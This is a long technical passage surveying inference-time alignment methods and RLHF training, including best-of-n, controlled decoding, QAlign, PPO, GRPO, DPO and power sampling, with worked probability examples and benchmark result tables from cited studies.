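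If win rate is the right objective, best-of-n is close to optimal. Gui and colleagues calculate the highest win rate that any distribution can achieve at each KL divergence, and best-of-n falls short of it by less than one percentage point, with the largest gap at n = 2.

The gaps between rewards can also be set deliberately. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, consider a model that gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. If the user values the neutral answer one point more and β = 1, the tilted distribution still gives the slanted answer 77% of the time. Widening the gap to three points reduces this to 31%. They prove that if rewards must lie between 0 and some maximum, it is best for the user to give the maximum to every answer above a cut-off and 0 to every answer below it, with a different cut-off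 for each prompt.

To test the theory, Gui and colleagues trained a supervised fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B to imitate best-of-8 without drawing eight drafts for every answer. They compared it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, and with a variant called IPO. On a dialogue task, all three methods could reach a win rate of about 85%. The model that imitated best-of-8 kept its answers close to their original length, as best-of-8 itself did, while DPO and IPO nearly doubled it. The estimated KL divergence did not reflect these differences in length, so users may notice a difference in the answers even when the measured divergence is small. The same public reward model ranked the drafts and judged the winners, so the win rates do not measure what people would prefer. The experiment also did not test RLHF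 with an explicit reward model.

### An early comparison with reinforcement learning

*WebGPT* (2021) compares sampling several answers with reinforcement learning. Researchers at OpenAI fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 on human demonstrations of answering questions with a web browser, and trained a reward model on people's comparisons of answers. With the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model, people preferred the answer the reward model scored highest out of 64 to a single sampled answer 68% of the time. When the researchers instead trained that model by reinforcement learning against the reward model, people preferred its answers to the fine-tuned model's single answers only 58% of the time.

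Best-of-64 used 64 times as many attempts per question, so this is not a comparison at equal compute. The researchers suggest other reasons for the gap. The web is unpredictable, and a system that makes 64 attempts can visit many more sites and then judge what it found with hindsight. The reward model had learned mainly from answers by the fine-tuned model and by best-of-n, so it may have been less reliable on answers produced by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also needs careful tuning, unlike best-of-n.

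Combining reinforcement learning with best-of-n was little better than best-of-n alone. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning made the model's answers less varied, which left less to choose between. Another is that both methods exploit the same errors in the reward model.

If the reward model had matched the judges perfectly, best-of-64 would have won up to 98.5% of the time, rather than 68%. Some of the shortfall must come from disagreement among the judges, but some probably comes from the reward model picking answers that people did not like.

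### When good answers are rare

Best-of-n can only return an answer that the frozen model has written. If each draft has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being good, the chance that 16 drafts include at least one good answer is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or 1.6%. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 drafts.

| Drafts (n) | Maximum win rate | Maximum KL divergence (nats) | Chance of drawing a 1-in-1,000 answer |
|---|---|---|---|
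| 4 | 80% | 0.64 | 0.4% |
| 16 | 94% | 1.84 | 1.6% |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 | 6.2% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 5.91 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 99.97% | 7.01 | 95% |

A high win rate is therefore weak evidence of coverage. Best-of-16 beats an ordinary draft almost every time but still misses the rare answer more than 98% of the time. Best-of-n can also multiply an answer's probability by at most n, as the formula for its output implies. So it suits a model that often, but not reliably, writes good answers, and it is a poor way to get a model to do something it almost never does.

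Drawing thousands of drafts takes a lot of compute, and it can lead to a worse answer if the score is imperfect. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) reports that on the GSM8K word problems, the reward model's score kept rising with the number of drafts, while accuracy peaked and then fell.

One way to find rare answers with less compute is to score them before they are finished. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. A complete solution is correct about once in 1,000 attempts. If a scorer could correctly score each step as it was written, the model would need only two tries per step on average, or about 20 single-step attempts in total. However, it is difficult to score an unfinished answer reliably.

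### Choosing tokens by their likely reward

In principle, there is an exact rule for this. For each possible next token z, multiply the frozen model's probability by the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways in which the frozen model might finish the answer, and then rescale:

π⋆(z | text so far) ∝ π₀(z | text so far) · E[exp(r/β) | text so far, z].

Choosing every token this way produces the tilted distribution. Suppose that in the four-answer example A and D begin with "Sure", and B and C begin with "Well". The average of exp(r) is 2.74 after "Sure" and 4.28 after "Well", so with β = 1 the rule lowers the probability of "Sure" from 0.55 to 0.44. One can calculate these averages directly for four answers, but for a real model any practical method has to estimate the value of a partial answer.

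*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced controlled decoding, which keeps the language model frozen but trains a separate value network to make this estimate. One way is to have the frozen model write many complete answers, score them, and train the network to predict the final score from each partial answer. During generation, the method multiplies each token's probability by exp(λV), where V is the predicted score and λ sets the strength of the steering, as 1/β does in the tilted distribution.

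The method takes the exponential of the average reward, while the exact rule averages the exponential of the reward. The method therefore gives less probability than the exact rule to openings that usually lead to poor answers but occasionally lead to excellent ones. In the example, even a perfect value network with λ = 1 would give "Sure" a probability of 0.30 instead of 0.44, and D a probability of 0.20 instead of 0.29. Mudgal and colleagues' rule is optimal for an objective that considers one token at a time, which they note is more restrictive than the whole-answer objective in RLHF.

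Mudgal and colleagues also propose a version that works on blocks of text. The frozen model writes K possible continuations of a fixed length, the value network scores them, and the highest-scoring one is added to the answer. Using PaLM 2-XXS, a small model they describe as pretrained, they matched the reward of ordinary best-of-n with up to 10 times fewer samples. The user can also start reading after the first block. But choosing the best block repeatedly moves the output further from the original model than choosing once. With four candidates per block, the upper bound on the KL divergence rises from 0.64 nats for one block to 6.4 for ten.

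The value network is the weak point of controlled decoding. Wang and colleagues could not get the method to work well for Llama3-8B-Instruct, a post-trained model, on a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. They trained the value network on ten answers to each of 10,000 prompts. With one reward model, the average reward fell quickly as they increased the steering strength. With another, the best setting raised the average reward by only 0.06 points, which they regard as indistinguishable from noise. Doubling the training data did not help, nor did trying other learning rates and network designs.

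The same procedure did help Qwen3-8B, whose average reward rose from 2.76 to 3.09 on the same dataset. ARGS, a simpler method with no value network, helped both models. It applies the reward model directly to each candidate token, as if the answer ended there. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, it raised the average reward from −0.24 to 1.87. Wang and colleagues therefore suspect that the value network failed to generalise from the training prompts to the test prompts. Their own method builds on controlled decoding, so they had no reason to want it to fail. So their result is good evidence that a value network can be hard to train, though not that controlled decoding fails in general.

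### Correcting the estimates with complete answers

Sequential Monte Carlo makes a poor value estimate less damaging. It extends many partial answers at once, perhaps a few hundred, and goes through these steps:

1. Add a few tokens to every partial answer with the frozen model.
2. Weight each one by how much its estimated value has risen since the last round.
3. Draw a new set in proportion to the weights, so that promising partial answers appear several times and weak ones disappear.
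4. When the answers are complete, use exp(r/β) in place of the estimate for the last weighting, and pick one answer in proportion to its weight.

The last step uses the real score, so errors in the earlier estimates cancel out as the number of partial answers grows. With controlled decoding's values in the "Sure" and "Well" example, the first round leaves too few answers that begin with "Sure". The final weights correct this, and D returns to 29%. But with only a few partial answers, D may be dropped in the first round, and later weighting cannot restore it.

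Faria and Smith avoid estimating partial answers altogether. Their method, QAlign, starts with one complete answer and revises it repeatedly. At each step, it picks a random position, keeps the text before it and has the frozen model rewrite the rest. It then accepts the new answer with probability

min(1, exp((r_new − r_old)/β) · length_old/length_new).

A higher-scoring answer of the same length always replaces the old one. With β = 1, an answer that scores one point lower replaces it 37% of the time, which lets the process move on from an answer that is good but not the best. The frozen model's probabilities do not appear in the formula because the model generates the revisions, so its probabilities cancel. QAlign therefore only needs to continue a text and score the result. If it runs long enough, the answers it visits follow the tilted distribution.

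Running QAlign for longer gives a closer approximation to the same target, whereas increasing n in best-of-n changes the target, because it is like lowering β. QAlign's approximation can improve slowly. In a 500-token answer, it rewrites the first token only about once every 500 steps, so a bad opening can remain for a long time.

Faria and Smith tested QAlign on the supervised fine-tuned version of Tülu 3 8B, with 1,024 samples per question. They compared it with best-of-n, majority voting and weighted voting, in which each answer's vote is proportional to exp(r/β). They also tested majority voting on a version of the same model trained further with DPO. The table gives average scores on five benchmarks covering mathematics, knowledge, truthfulness and instruction following.

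| Model | Method | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | Best-of-n | 53.5 |
| Fine-tuned | Weighted voting | 59.2 |
| Fine-tuned | Majority voting | 62.3 |
| Fine-tuned | QAlign | 67.1 |
| Trained further with DPO | Majority voting | 65.6 |

QAlign also ends with a vote among the answers it has visited or, for open-ended tasks, picks the answer most similar to the others. Much of its lead over best-of-n may come from voting, since majority voting without any reward model was 8.8 points better than best-of-n. Its lead over DPO is small and comes mostly from one benchmark. QAlign scored 51.5 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, against 45.4 for the DPO model. It was 2.2 points ahead on competition mathematics and slightly behind on the other three benchmarks. So a frozen, fine-tuned model with a good sampler can match a further-trained one on these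 tasks, if the user can generate about a thousand samples per question.

### Following the reward model's gradient

All these methods use only the frozen model to propose text. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) uses the reward model to suggest tokens as well. Its method, GGRO, intervenes where the frozen model is uncertain about the next token, as measured by the entropy of the next-token distribution. There, it calculates the gradient of the reward with respect to the tokens, inserts the token estimated to raise the reward most, and lets the frozen model continue to the next uncertain point. It repeats this a few times and keeps the segment with the highest reward.

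Lin and Zhang compared GGRO with best-of-64 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a post-trained model. The last column gives the time needed for 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

| Method | Helpfulness score | MMLU-Pro accuracy | Successful attacks | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 8.03 | 44.1% | 54.0% | – |
| Best-of-64 | 8.67 | 52.5% | 34.3% | 1,293 |
| GGRO | 8.75 | 54.0% | 26.2% | 367 |

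GGRO's largest advantage was against attacks that force the model to begin its answer as if it had agreed to a harmful request. This fits the coverage argument, because a refusal is unlikely after such an opening, so best-of-n has few good drafts to choose from. Sampling segments in the usual way, without gradients, raised the attack success rate by 12 percentage points but lowered MMLU-Pro accuracy by only about one point. GGRO refused 3.6% of harmless requests, compared with 0.4% for best-of-64.

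GGRO's benefit may depend on how good the models are. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a weaker reward model, GGRO still resisted more attacks than best-of-64, but the two scored almost the same on helpfulness and reasoning. GGRO also needs the reward model's gradients and the frozen model's token probabilities, so unlike best-of-n and QAlign, it cannot work through an interface that returns only text.

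## Training the goal into the weights with RLHF

RLHF searches during training and stores the result in the weights, so the finished model can answer with a single draft, whereas best-of-n and the other sampling methods repeat their search for every question. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) used RLHF to train models to summarise Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) extended it to instructions of all kinds, and the resulting models, called InstructGPT, set the pattern for later work.

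### From demonstrations to a reward model

Ouyang and colleagues started with GPT-3, a base model. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and supervised fine-tuning on roughly 13,000 prompts trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. This gives reinforcement learning a sensible starting point, because a model that responds to questions with more questions would rarely write anything worth rewarding.

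The contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 other prompts. Most of these answers came from the fine-tuned models. Ranking is a quick way to collect comparisons, because a ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs.

The reward model is a copy of a fine-tuned language model with a new final layer that outputs one number. If a contractor preferred answer y_w to answer y_l for prompt x, the training loss is

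L = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to the contractor's choice. It is 0.31 if the preferred answer scores one point higher than the other and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. In the second case, the gradient on the two scores is also about 2.7 times as large.

Ouyang and colleagues found that reward models predicted 72% of the choices made by the contractors whose judgments they were trained on, and 70% of those made by other contractors. Two contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so the reward models predicted a contractor's choice about as well as another contractor's choice did. A model that always predicted the majority choice would do better.

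### What one update does

The reinforcement learning stage needs prompts but no new human labels. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm subtracts the KL penalty:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ).

Here π₀ is the model after supervised fine-tuning. The algorithm then subtracts a baseline, which is an estimate of the reward the model usually gets on this prompt. The difference is the advantage, A. The update moves the weights in the direction

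A · ∇ log π(y | x).

The gradient ∇ log π(y | x) points towards weights that make y more likely. The update therefore makes answers that score above the baseline more likely and those that score below it less likely.

Suppose the model in the four-answer example samples C, with reward 2, and A, with reward 0. Training has just begun, so the penalty is zero. The baseline is the average of the two rewards, 1, so C has an advantage of +1 and A has an advantage of −1. The model computes probabilities from a raw score for each option, and adding 0.1 to an option's raw score multiplies its odds by about 1.1. Suppose the update adds 0.1 to C's raw score and subtracts 0.1 from A's.

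| Answer | Reward | Sampled | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | Yes | 50.0% | 46.7% |
| B | 1 | No | 30.0% | 31.0% |
| C | 2 | Yes | 15.0% | 17.1% |
| D | 3 | No | 5.0% | 5.2% |

D has the highest reward, but its probability rises very little because the model did not sample it. In a real network, all the answers depend on the same weights, so an update on C can also raise or lower D's probability in ways that are hard to predict.

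As C becomes more common than it was under π₀, its penalty grows and its advantage shrinks. The updates cancel out on average once every answer has the same penalised reward, since no answer then scores above the baseline. In this example, that happens at the tilted distribution, where the penalised reward is 1.23 for all four answers.

Developers can also repeat the process by collecting comparisons of the new model's answers, training a new reward model on them and using it to train the language model further. This matters because the first reward model learned mostly from the old model's answers.

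### PPO, GRPO and DPO

A reward for a whole answer doesn't show which of its several hundred tokens helped. Stiennon and Ouyang both used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains a second network, the critic, to predict the final reward from a partial answer. If the prediction rises from 0.4 to 0.7 after a token, that token seems to have helped. PPO combines these predictions with the actual reward, and a setting controls how much it relies on the critic.

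PPO also limits the size of each change. It multiplies a token's advantage by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. Once this ratio passes a limit such as 1.2, raising a good token's probability further no longer improves the training objective. This makes it safer to use one batch of answers for several updates.

The critic takes memory and computation. In Stiennon and colleagues' experiments, it was as large as the language model. They gave it separate weights because training a shared network could damage the language model early on.

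*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which has no critic. For each prompt, it samples a group of answers and calculates

A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If 8 of 16 answers pass a check, GRPO gives each passing answer an advantage of +1 and each failing answer −1. If only one passes, its advantage is +3.87 and each failure's is −0.26, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so training on a correct solution also reinforces any bad step in it. In *DeepSeekMath*, GRPO raised a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model's score on the MATH competition problems from 46.8% to 51.7%.

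Some versions of GRPO also drop the KL penalty, including those in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025). *Reasoning Curriculum* drops it to encourage exploration. Without the penalty, the tilted distribution is no longer the target, and only the limited number and size of the updates keep the model near its starting point. Dropping the penalty is easier to justify when the reward comes from an automatic check than when it comes from a reward model, whose scores may be wrong on unfamiliar text.

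Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the reinforcement learning altogether. They started from the expression for the reward given earlier, r = β log(π⋆/π₀) + β log Z. The Z term is the same for both answers and cancels, which leaves a loss that depends only on the language model:

L = −log σ( β log[π(y_w | x)/π₀(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x)/π₀(y_l | x)] ).

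This is the reward model's loss with β log(π/π₀) in place of r. Each update pushes the model towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one, and the push is stronger when the model ranks them in the wrong order. DPO doesn't need a critic or any sampling during training. On models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that it matched or beat PPO at summarisation and dialogue.

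The drawback of DPO is that its comparisons stay fixed while the model changes. Unlike PPO and GRPO, it gets no scores for answers that the model has only recently started to write. The DPO loss can also fall when both answers in a comparison become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls faster. The lost probability may then go to answers that nobody has compared.

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observes that reinforcement learning takes far more infrastructure than DPO but still has an overall advantage, which he finds hard to quantify. DPO remains useful as an early stage. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) uses it in a preference stage before four stages of reinforcement learning.

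### When a critic pays for itself

After DeepSeek's success with GRPO, most open-source developers stopped using critics. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Scale AI, tested that decision in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO and GRPO used the same update rule, starting model and number of attempts per update. They differed in how they estimated the advantage and in the number of attempts at each prompt.

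A critic makes the updates less noisy, but its mistakes can push them consistently in the wrong direction. Averaging over more attempts reduces the noise but does nothing about these mistakes. Wei and colleagues approximate how closely an update based on B attempts follows the ideal direction as

c / √(1 + ν/B),

where ν measures the noise and c is the best alignment that any number of attempts can reach. Suppose that c is 0.8 and ν is 100 with a critic, and that c is 1 and ν is 400 without one. With 100 attempts, the critic wins by 0.57 to 0.45. With 1,000 attempts, it loses by 0.76 to 0.85.

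The experiments with language models mostly fit this pattern. In mathematics, with the base model Qwen2.5-3B, the best version of PPO led GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points when each update used 4 or 16 attempts. With 1,024 or more, GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO. In the other task, completing jobs in a computer terminal with the post-trained Qwen3.5-4B as the starting model, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at 128 or 512 attempts per update, and the two methods tied at 2,048.

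These differences affect how much computation training takes. In the terminal task, PPO with 128 attempts per update matched GRPO with 512 and took 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. With 2,048 attempts per update, GRPO matched PPO and needed 18% to 29% less computation. So PPO's critic is worth training when each update uses few attempts, but mostly adds computation when each uses many.

Long tasks also favour a critic. In a simulated pendulum task with 5 actions, GRPO needed only 4 attempts per update to beat the version of PPO that relied most on its critic. With 200 actions, GRPO needed 65,536 attempts per update. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) shows that the median software engineering attempt in training at Microsoft AI takes 93 minutes and 249 turns, so critics may well become common again. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026)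 reports that training with a carefully designed critic matched or beat a group-based method on mathematics with only one sampled answer per prompt.

It is less clear whether these results apply to human preferences. All the language model rewards in Wei and colleagues' study came from automatic checks, and the critics were given reference answers or grading tests hidden from the language model. A request for a kind letter has no reference answer, so a critic would have less information. The terminal results also come from only one training run per setting.

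### From early results to current practice

Stiennon and colleagues asked people to compare the models' summaries with those written by the Reddit users themselves. People preferred the summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times larger. Some of the improvement came from longer summaries, but after a correction for length, people still preferred the summaries from a 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model about 65% of the time.

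Ouyang and colleagues found that contractors preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3 85% of the time. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-size GPT-3. In a direct comparison between training a base model and steering it, they preferred the larger InstructGPT 71% of the time to GPT-3 with examples in its prompt. To write that prompt, two of the researchers each spent an hour on candidates, and the team used the one with the highest reward-model score.

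InstructGPT had also learned from demonstrations, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. But in a separate comparison, it won 73% of the time against a model that had only supervised fine-tuning. The training also lowered scores on some standard language tests until the researchers mixed in more of GPT-3's original training.

Post-training has since grown many more stages, as Lambert's book and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on NVIDIA's open models, describe.

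| Model | Year | Main stages after the base model |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 2022 | Demonstrations; reward model; PPO |
| Tülu 3 | 2024 | About 1 million instruction examples; about 1 million preference pairs; RLVR on about 10,000 prompts |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | Worked reasoning examples; long RLVR run; fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples; reinforcement learning with mixed rewards |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 2026 | Supervised fine-tuning; reinforcement learning with mixed rewards; training of specialist models; merging them into one |

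For Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA used verifiable and preference rewards in the same reinforcement learning stage and sent each answer to the appropriate scorer. After 120 updates, it copied the model and trained the copies as specialists in areas such as reasoning, computer tasks and vision. It trained another specialist, for chat and human preferences, mainly through RLHF.

On-policy distillation then combined these specialists into one model. The model writes an answer, and the relevant specialist calculates how likely it would have been to write each token. A token's advantage is the natural logarithm of the specialist's probability divided by the model's. If the specialist gives a token probability 0.4 and the model gives it 0.1, the advantage is +1.39. Each token gets its own signal, so the method can assign credit without a critic, though it requires training the specialists first.

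Human judgement now shapes training less directly. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training without a conventional reward model. For tasks that a program can't check, the language model itself grades answers against written criteria, and reinforcement learning improves both its grading and its answers. DeepSeek still uses a small set of human annotations. The goal trained into the weights therefore depends heavily on how the model applies the criteria.

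### Making rare answers common

The main advantage of training over selection is that training changes the sampling distribution. Suppose a good answer has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and each update doubles its odds. After ten updates, the model gives that answer about half the time. Best-of-n would need around 700 drafts per question to return it as often, even with a perfect scorer.

Later updates can then build on earlier ones. A hard problem might take two unusual steps, each with a probability of 1 in 100, so that the model solves it once in 10,000 attempts. If easier problems need only the first step, training on them might raise that step's probability to 1 in 2. The model would then solve the hard problem once in 200 attempts, frequently enough for training to reinforce the second step. A frozen model would still solve it only once in 10,000 attempts, no matter how many easier problems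 it had solved.

The result of reinforcement learning does not have to be stored in the weights, though. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026) froze models that had not yet undergone reinforcement learning and trained 256 vectors to place in front of the prompt so that each model imitated its reinforcement-learned version. The vectors recovered at least 88% of the gain from reinforcement learning in all 23 settings, which covered mathematics, code and agent tasks. The frozen models could therefore already perform almost as well as the trained ones when given the right input. But like the activation vectors described earlier, this method requires training the model by reinforcement learning first.

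### Answers the model never samples

Training can't reward an answer that the model never samples, so the starting model's coverage limits training as well as selection. Like best-of-16, a group of 16 answers will usually miss a 1-in-1,000 answer. If every answer in the group fails, all 16 get the same reward, so GRPO gives each an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from that group. *Reasoning Curriculum* keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect answer. If each answer has a one-in-a-million chance of success, a run with 10,000 prompts and 16 answers to each has an 85% chance of producing no successes.

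A critic can't solve this problem, because if every reward is zero, it learns to predict zero. A graded score from a reward model helps more, because a slightly better answer can score slightly higher, which lets the language model improve in small steps. A pass-or-fail check gives no credit until the whole answer is right. Learning can also carry over from other prompts, so an answer the model has never sampled may still become more likely.

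The most direct solution is to train the model on answers it would not have written itself. These can come from human demonstrations or stronger models. For example, NVIDIA fine-tuned Nemotron 3.5 Super on mathematics and science solutions by Kimi K3, another company's model, before starting reinforcement learning.

However, NVIDIA reports that very long supervised fine-tuning can reduce the later gains from reinforcement learning. *RL Starts before RL* (2026) compared two ways of distilling a teacher into Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles text and images. One used a loss that lets the student concentrate on a few of the teacher's likely answers, and the other used a loss that penalises the student for leaving any of them out. The first student had the higher average score before reinforcement learning, 60.7 against 60.2, but the second scored higher afterwards, 64.9 against 63.0. The paper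 links this reversal to the alternative answers that the second student had kept. The best starting point for reinforcement learning may therefore be a model that still gives some probability to a wider range of answers, even if another model scores higher at that stage.

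## Whether better sampling from a base model matches reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with automatic checks can greatly raise a model's score on mathematics. Some of that gain may come from raising the probability of answers that were already fairly likely under the base model. If so, better sampling from the frozen base model should achieve much of the same gain without training the model or scoring its answers. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tested this idea with a method called power sampling. Later papers have made the method faster, and one has questioned why it works.

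### A target made from the model's own probabilities

Power sampling is designed to draw a whole answer x with probability proportional to p(x)^α, where p(x) is the base model's probability for that answer and α is greater than 1. With α = 4, Karan and Du's usual setting, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely as the other.

Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, point out that the tilted distribution, proportional to p(x) exp(r/β), becomes the power distribution when the reward r is log p(x) and β = 1/(α − 1). In that case exp(r/β) equals p(x)^(α−1), and multiplying by p(x) gives p(x)^α. So power sampling targets the same distribution as KL-penalised reinforcement learning that rewards answers for being likely under the base model.

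The target therefore contains no information about the user's goal, and sharpening helps only if likely answers tend to be good ones. Tomihari and Sato prove that as α increases, the expected true score changes at a rate equal to the covariance between that score and log p(x). So for a pass-or-fail check, accuracy rises if correct answers have a higher average log-probability than incorrect ones, and falls if they have a lower one. If a correct answer is a tenth as likely as a common mistake, α = 4 makes it one ten-thousandth as likely, even though a unit test would favour the correct answer.

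### Why a low temperature is not the same thing

Low-temperature sampling also sharpens a model's output, but one token at a time. At temperature 1/α, it raises each next-token probability to the power α, rescales the probabilities and samples a token.

Suppose a model writes two tokens, each of which is a or b, and never writes aa. The table uses α = 2.

| Answer | Base model | Low temperature | Power sampling |
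|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| ba | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| bb | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.22 |

Low-temperature sampling weights the first token a by 0.44² = 0.194 and b by (0.28 + 0.28)² = 0.314, so it picks a 38% of the time. Power sampling weights a by the same 0.194 but b by 0.28² + 0.28² = 0.157, so it picks a 55% of the time. Low temperature makes the most likely answer, ab, rarer than under the base model, because b is the more likely first token even though neither of its continuations is as likely as ab.

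*Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example closer to reasoning. A model guesses the answer to a sum 60% of the time and is right in 55% of those cases. Otherwise it works the sum out and is right 95% of the time, so its overall accuracy is 71%. With α = 4, low temperature raises accuracy only to 74%, because it makes guessing more common. Power sampling raises it to 86%.

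The example depends on the calculation having only one wording. If there were ten equally likely wordings, each would have a tenth of the probability, and power sampling would almost never choose any of them. Accuracy would then fall to 69%, below the base model's. Power sampling favours likely individual texts, which does not always mean favouring a likely method.

### Rewriting an answer block by block

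Nobody can compute the power distribution directly for a real model, since that would require adding up the probabilities of all possible answers. Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio of two answers' probabilities. Faria and Smith's QAlign revises answers in the same way, but with a reward model. Power sampling goes through these steps:

1. Extend the text by a block of 192 tokens, using the base model at temperature 1/α.
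2. Pick a random position anywhere in the text so far, keep what comes before it and write a new ending of the same length.
3. Decide at random whether to keep the new version, using the probability below.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then return to step 1, until the answer is complete.

The probability of keeping the new version is

min(1, (p(new)/p(old))^α · q(old)/q(new)),

where q is the probability of writing that ending at the low temperature. The second ratio corrects for the fact that the low temperature produces some endings more readily than others. If the new endings came from the base model at its normal temperature, the formula would simplify to (p(new)/p(old))^(α−1). With α = 4, a version half as likely as the current one would then replace it one time in eight.

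Working in blocks gives each stage a reasonable starting point. The algorithm can replace a bad opening before spending computation on the rest of the text.

### Results against GRPO

Karan and Du compared power sampling from two base models with versions of the same models trained with GRPO on problems from the MATH training set. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly, with one final answer per question.

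| Model | Method | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (code) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| | Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| | Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| | GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary sampling | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| | Low temperature | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 |
| | Power sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 |
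| | GRPO | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 |

On MATH500, power sampling achieves 87% of GRPO's gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Lowering the temperature alone achieves 67% of that gain, with almost no extra computation. Anyone who compares GRPO with a base model at its normal temperature is therefore crediting training with some improvement that lowering the temperature could also produce.

Power sampling's lead on HumanEval is less impressive than it looks. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the lead is six problems out of 164. The GRPO model had also trained only on mathematics, so a fairer test would include a model trained on code. The baseline for Qwen2.5-7B is doubtful too, because its scores for ordinary sampling on HumanEval and GPQA are identical to those of the mathematics model. In *Power-SMC*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) measured 64.0% on HumanEval for Qwen2.5-7B with ordinary sampling, a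 score that would beat both power sampling and GRPO.

Karan and Du report power sampling's largest lead over GRPO, nearly 60 points on HumanEval, for Phi-3.5-mini-instruct. They call it a base model, but it had already been through post-training. We can learn little about power sampling from this comparison because the GRPO run went badly, raising the model's MATH500 score only from 40.0% to 40.6% and lowering its HumanEval score from 21.3% to 13.4%.

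The evidence that power sampling gives more varied answers than GRPO is more convincing. Azizi and colleagues drew up to 16 answers per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500 and counted a problem as solved if any answer was right. The share of problems solved this way, called pass@k, reached about 98% with power sampling but levelled off near 90% after GRPO. Karan and Du had found the same pattern. Ji and colleagues found that 83% of the GRPO model's answers were duplicates, compared with 63% for their version of power sampling.

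### Token cost and faster samplers

Rewriting is expensive. When the text is k blocks of B tokens long, a rewrite starts at a random position and so regenerates kB/2 tokens on average. With N rewrites per block and an answer of T tokens, the total is

N · (B/2) · (1 + 2 + … + T/B) ≈ N·T²/(4B).

For an answer of T tokens, the method generates N·T/(4B) times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Answers in Karan and Du's MATH500 experiments averaged 679 tokens, so with N = 10 and B = 192 the ratio is 8.84.

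This approximation is too low for such short answers because it drops terms that matter when there are only a few blocks. Azizi and colleagues keep those terms and get 1 + N(T/B + 1)/4, which is about 12 for the same settings. The multiple grows with length, so an answer ten times as long would need about 92 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

The algorithm must also do the rewrites one after another, so a user waits longer than expected from the token count. In Azizi and colleagues' tests on MATH500, it took 16 to 28 times as long as ordinary sampling. Two later methods aim at the same target with less delay.

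Ji and colleagues correct the low-temperature probabilities directly by multiplying each token's weight by the average of p(continuation)^(α−1) over the base model's possible continuations. In the two-token example, this average is 1 after a and 0.5 after b, which reduces b's low-temperature weight of 0.314 to power sampling's 0.157. For a real model, they estimate the average from eight sampled continuations of each of eight candidates. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, this took 0.22 minutes per question instead of 2.5 and scored 75.8%.

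Azizi and colleagues' method, Power-SMC, uses sequential Monte Carlo, which was described earlier for reward models. It extends 64 partial answers at low temperature and copies or drops them according to the power distribution. It scored 76.1% with the same model and took about 1.5 times as long as ordinary sampling. This saves time but not computation, because the hardware still generates 64 answers at once.

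### Whether the samplers reach their target

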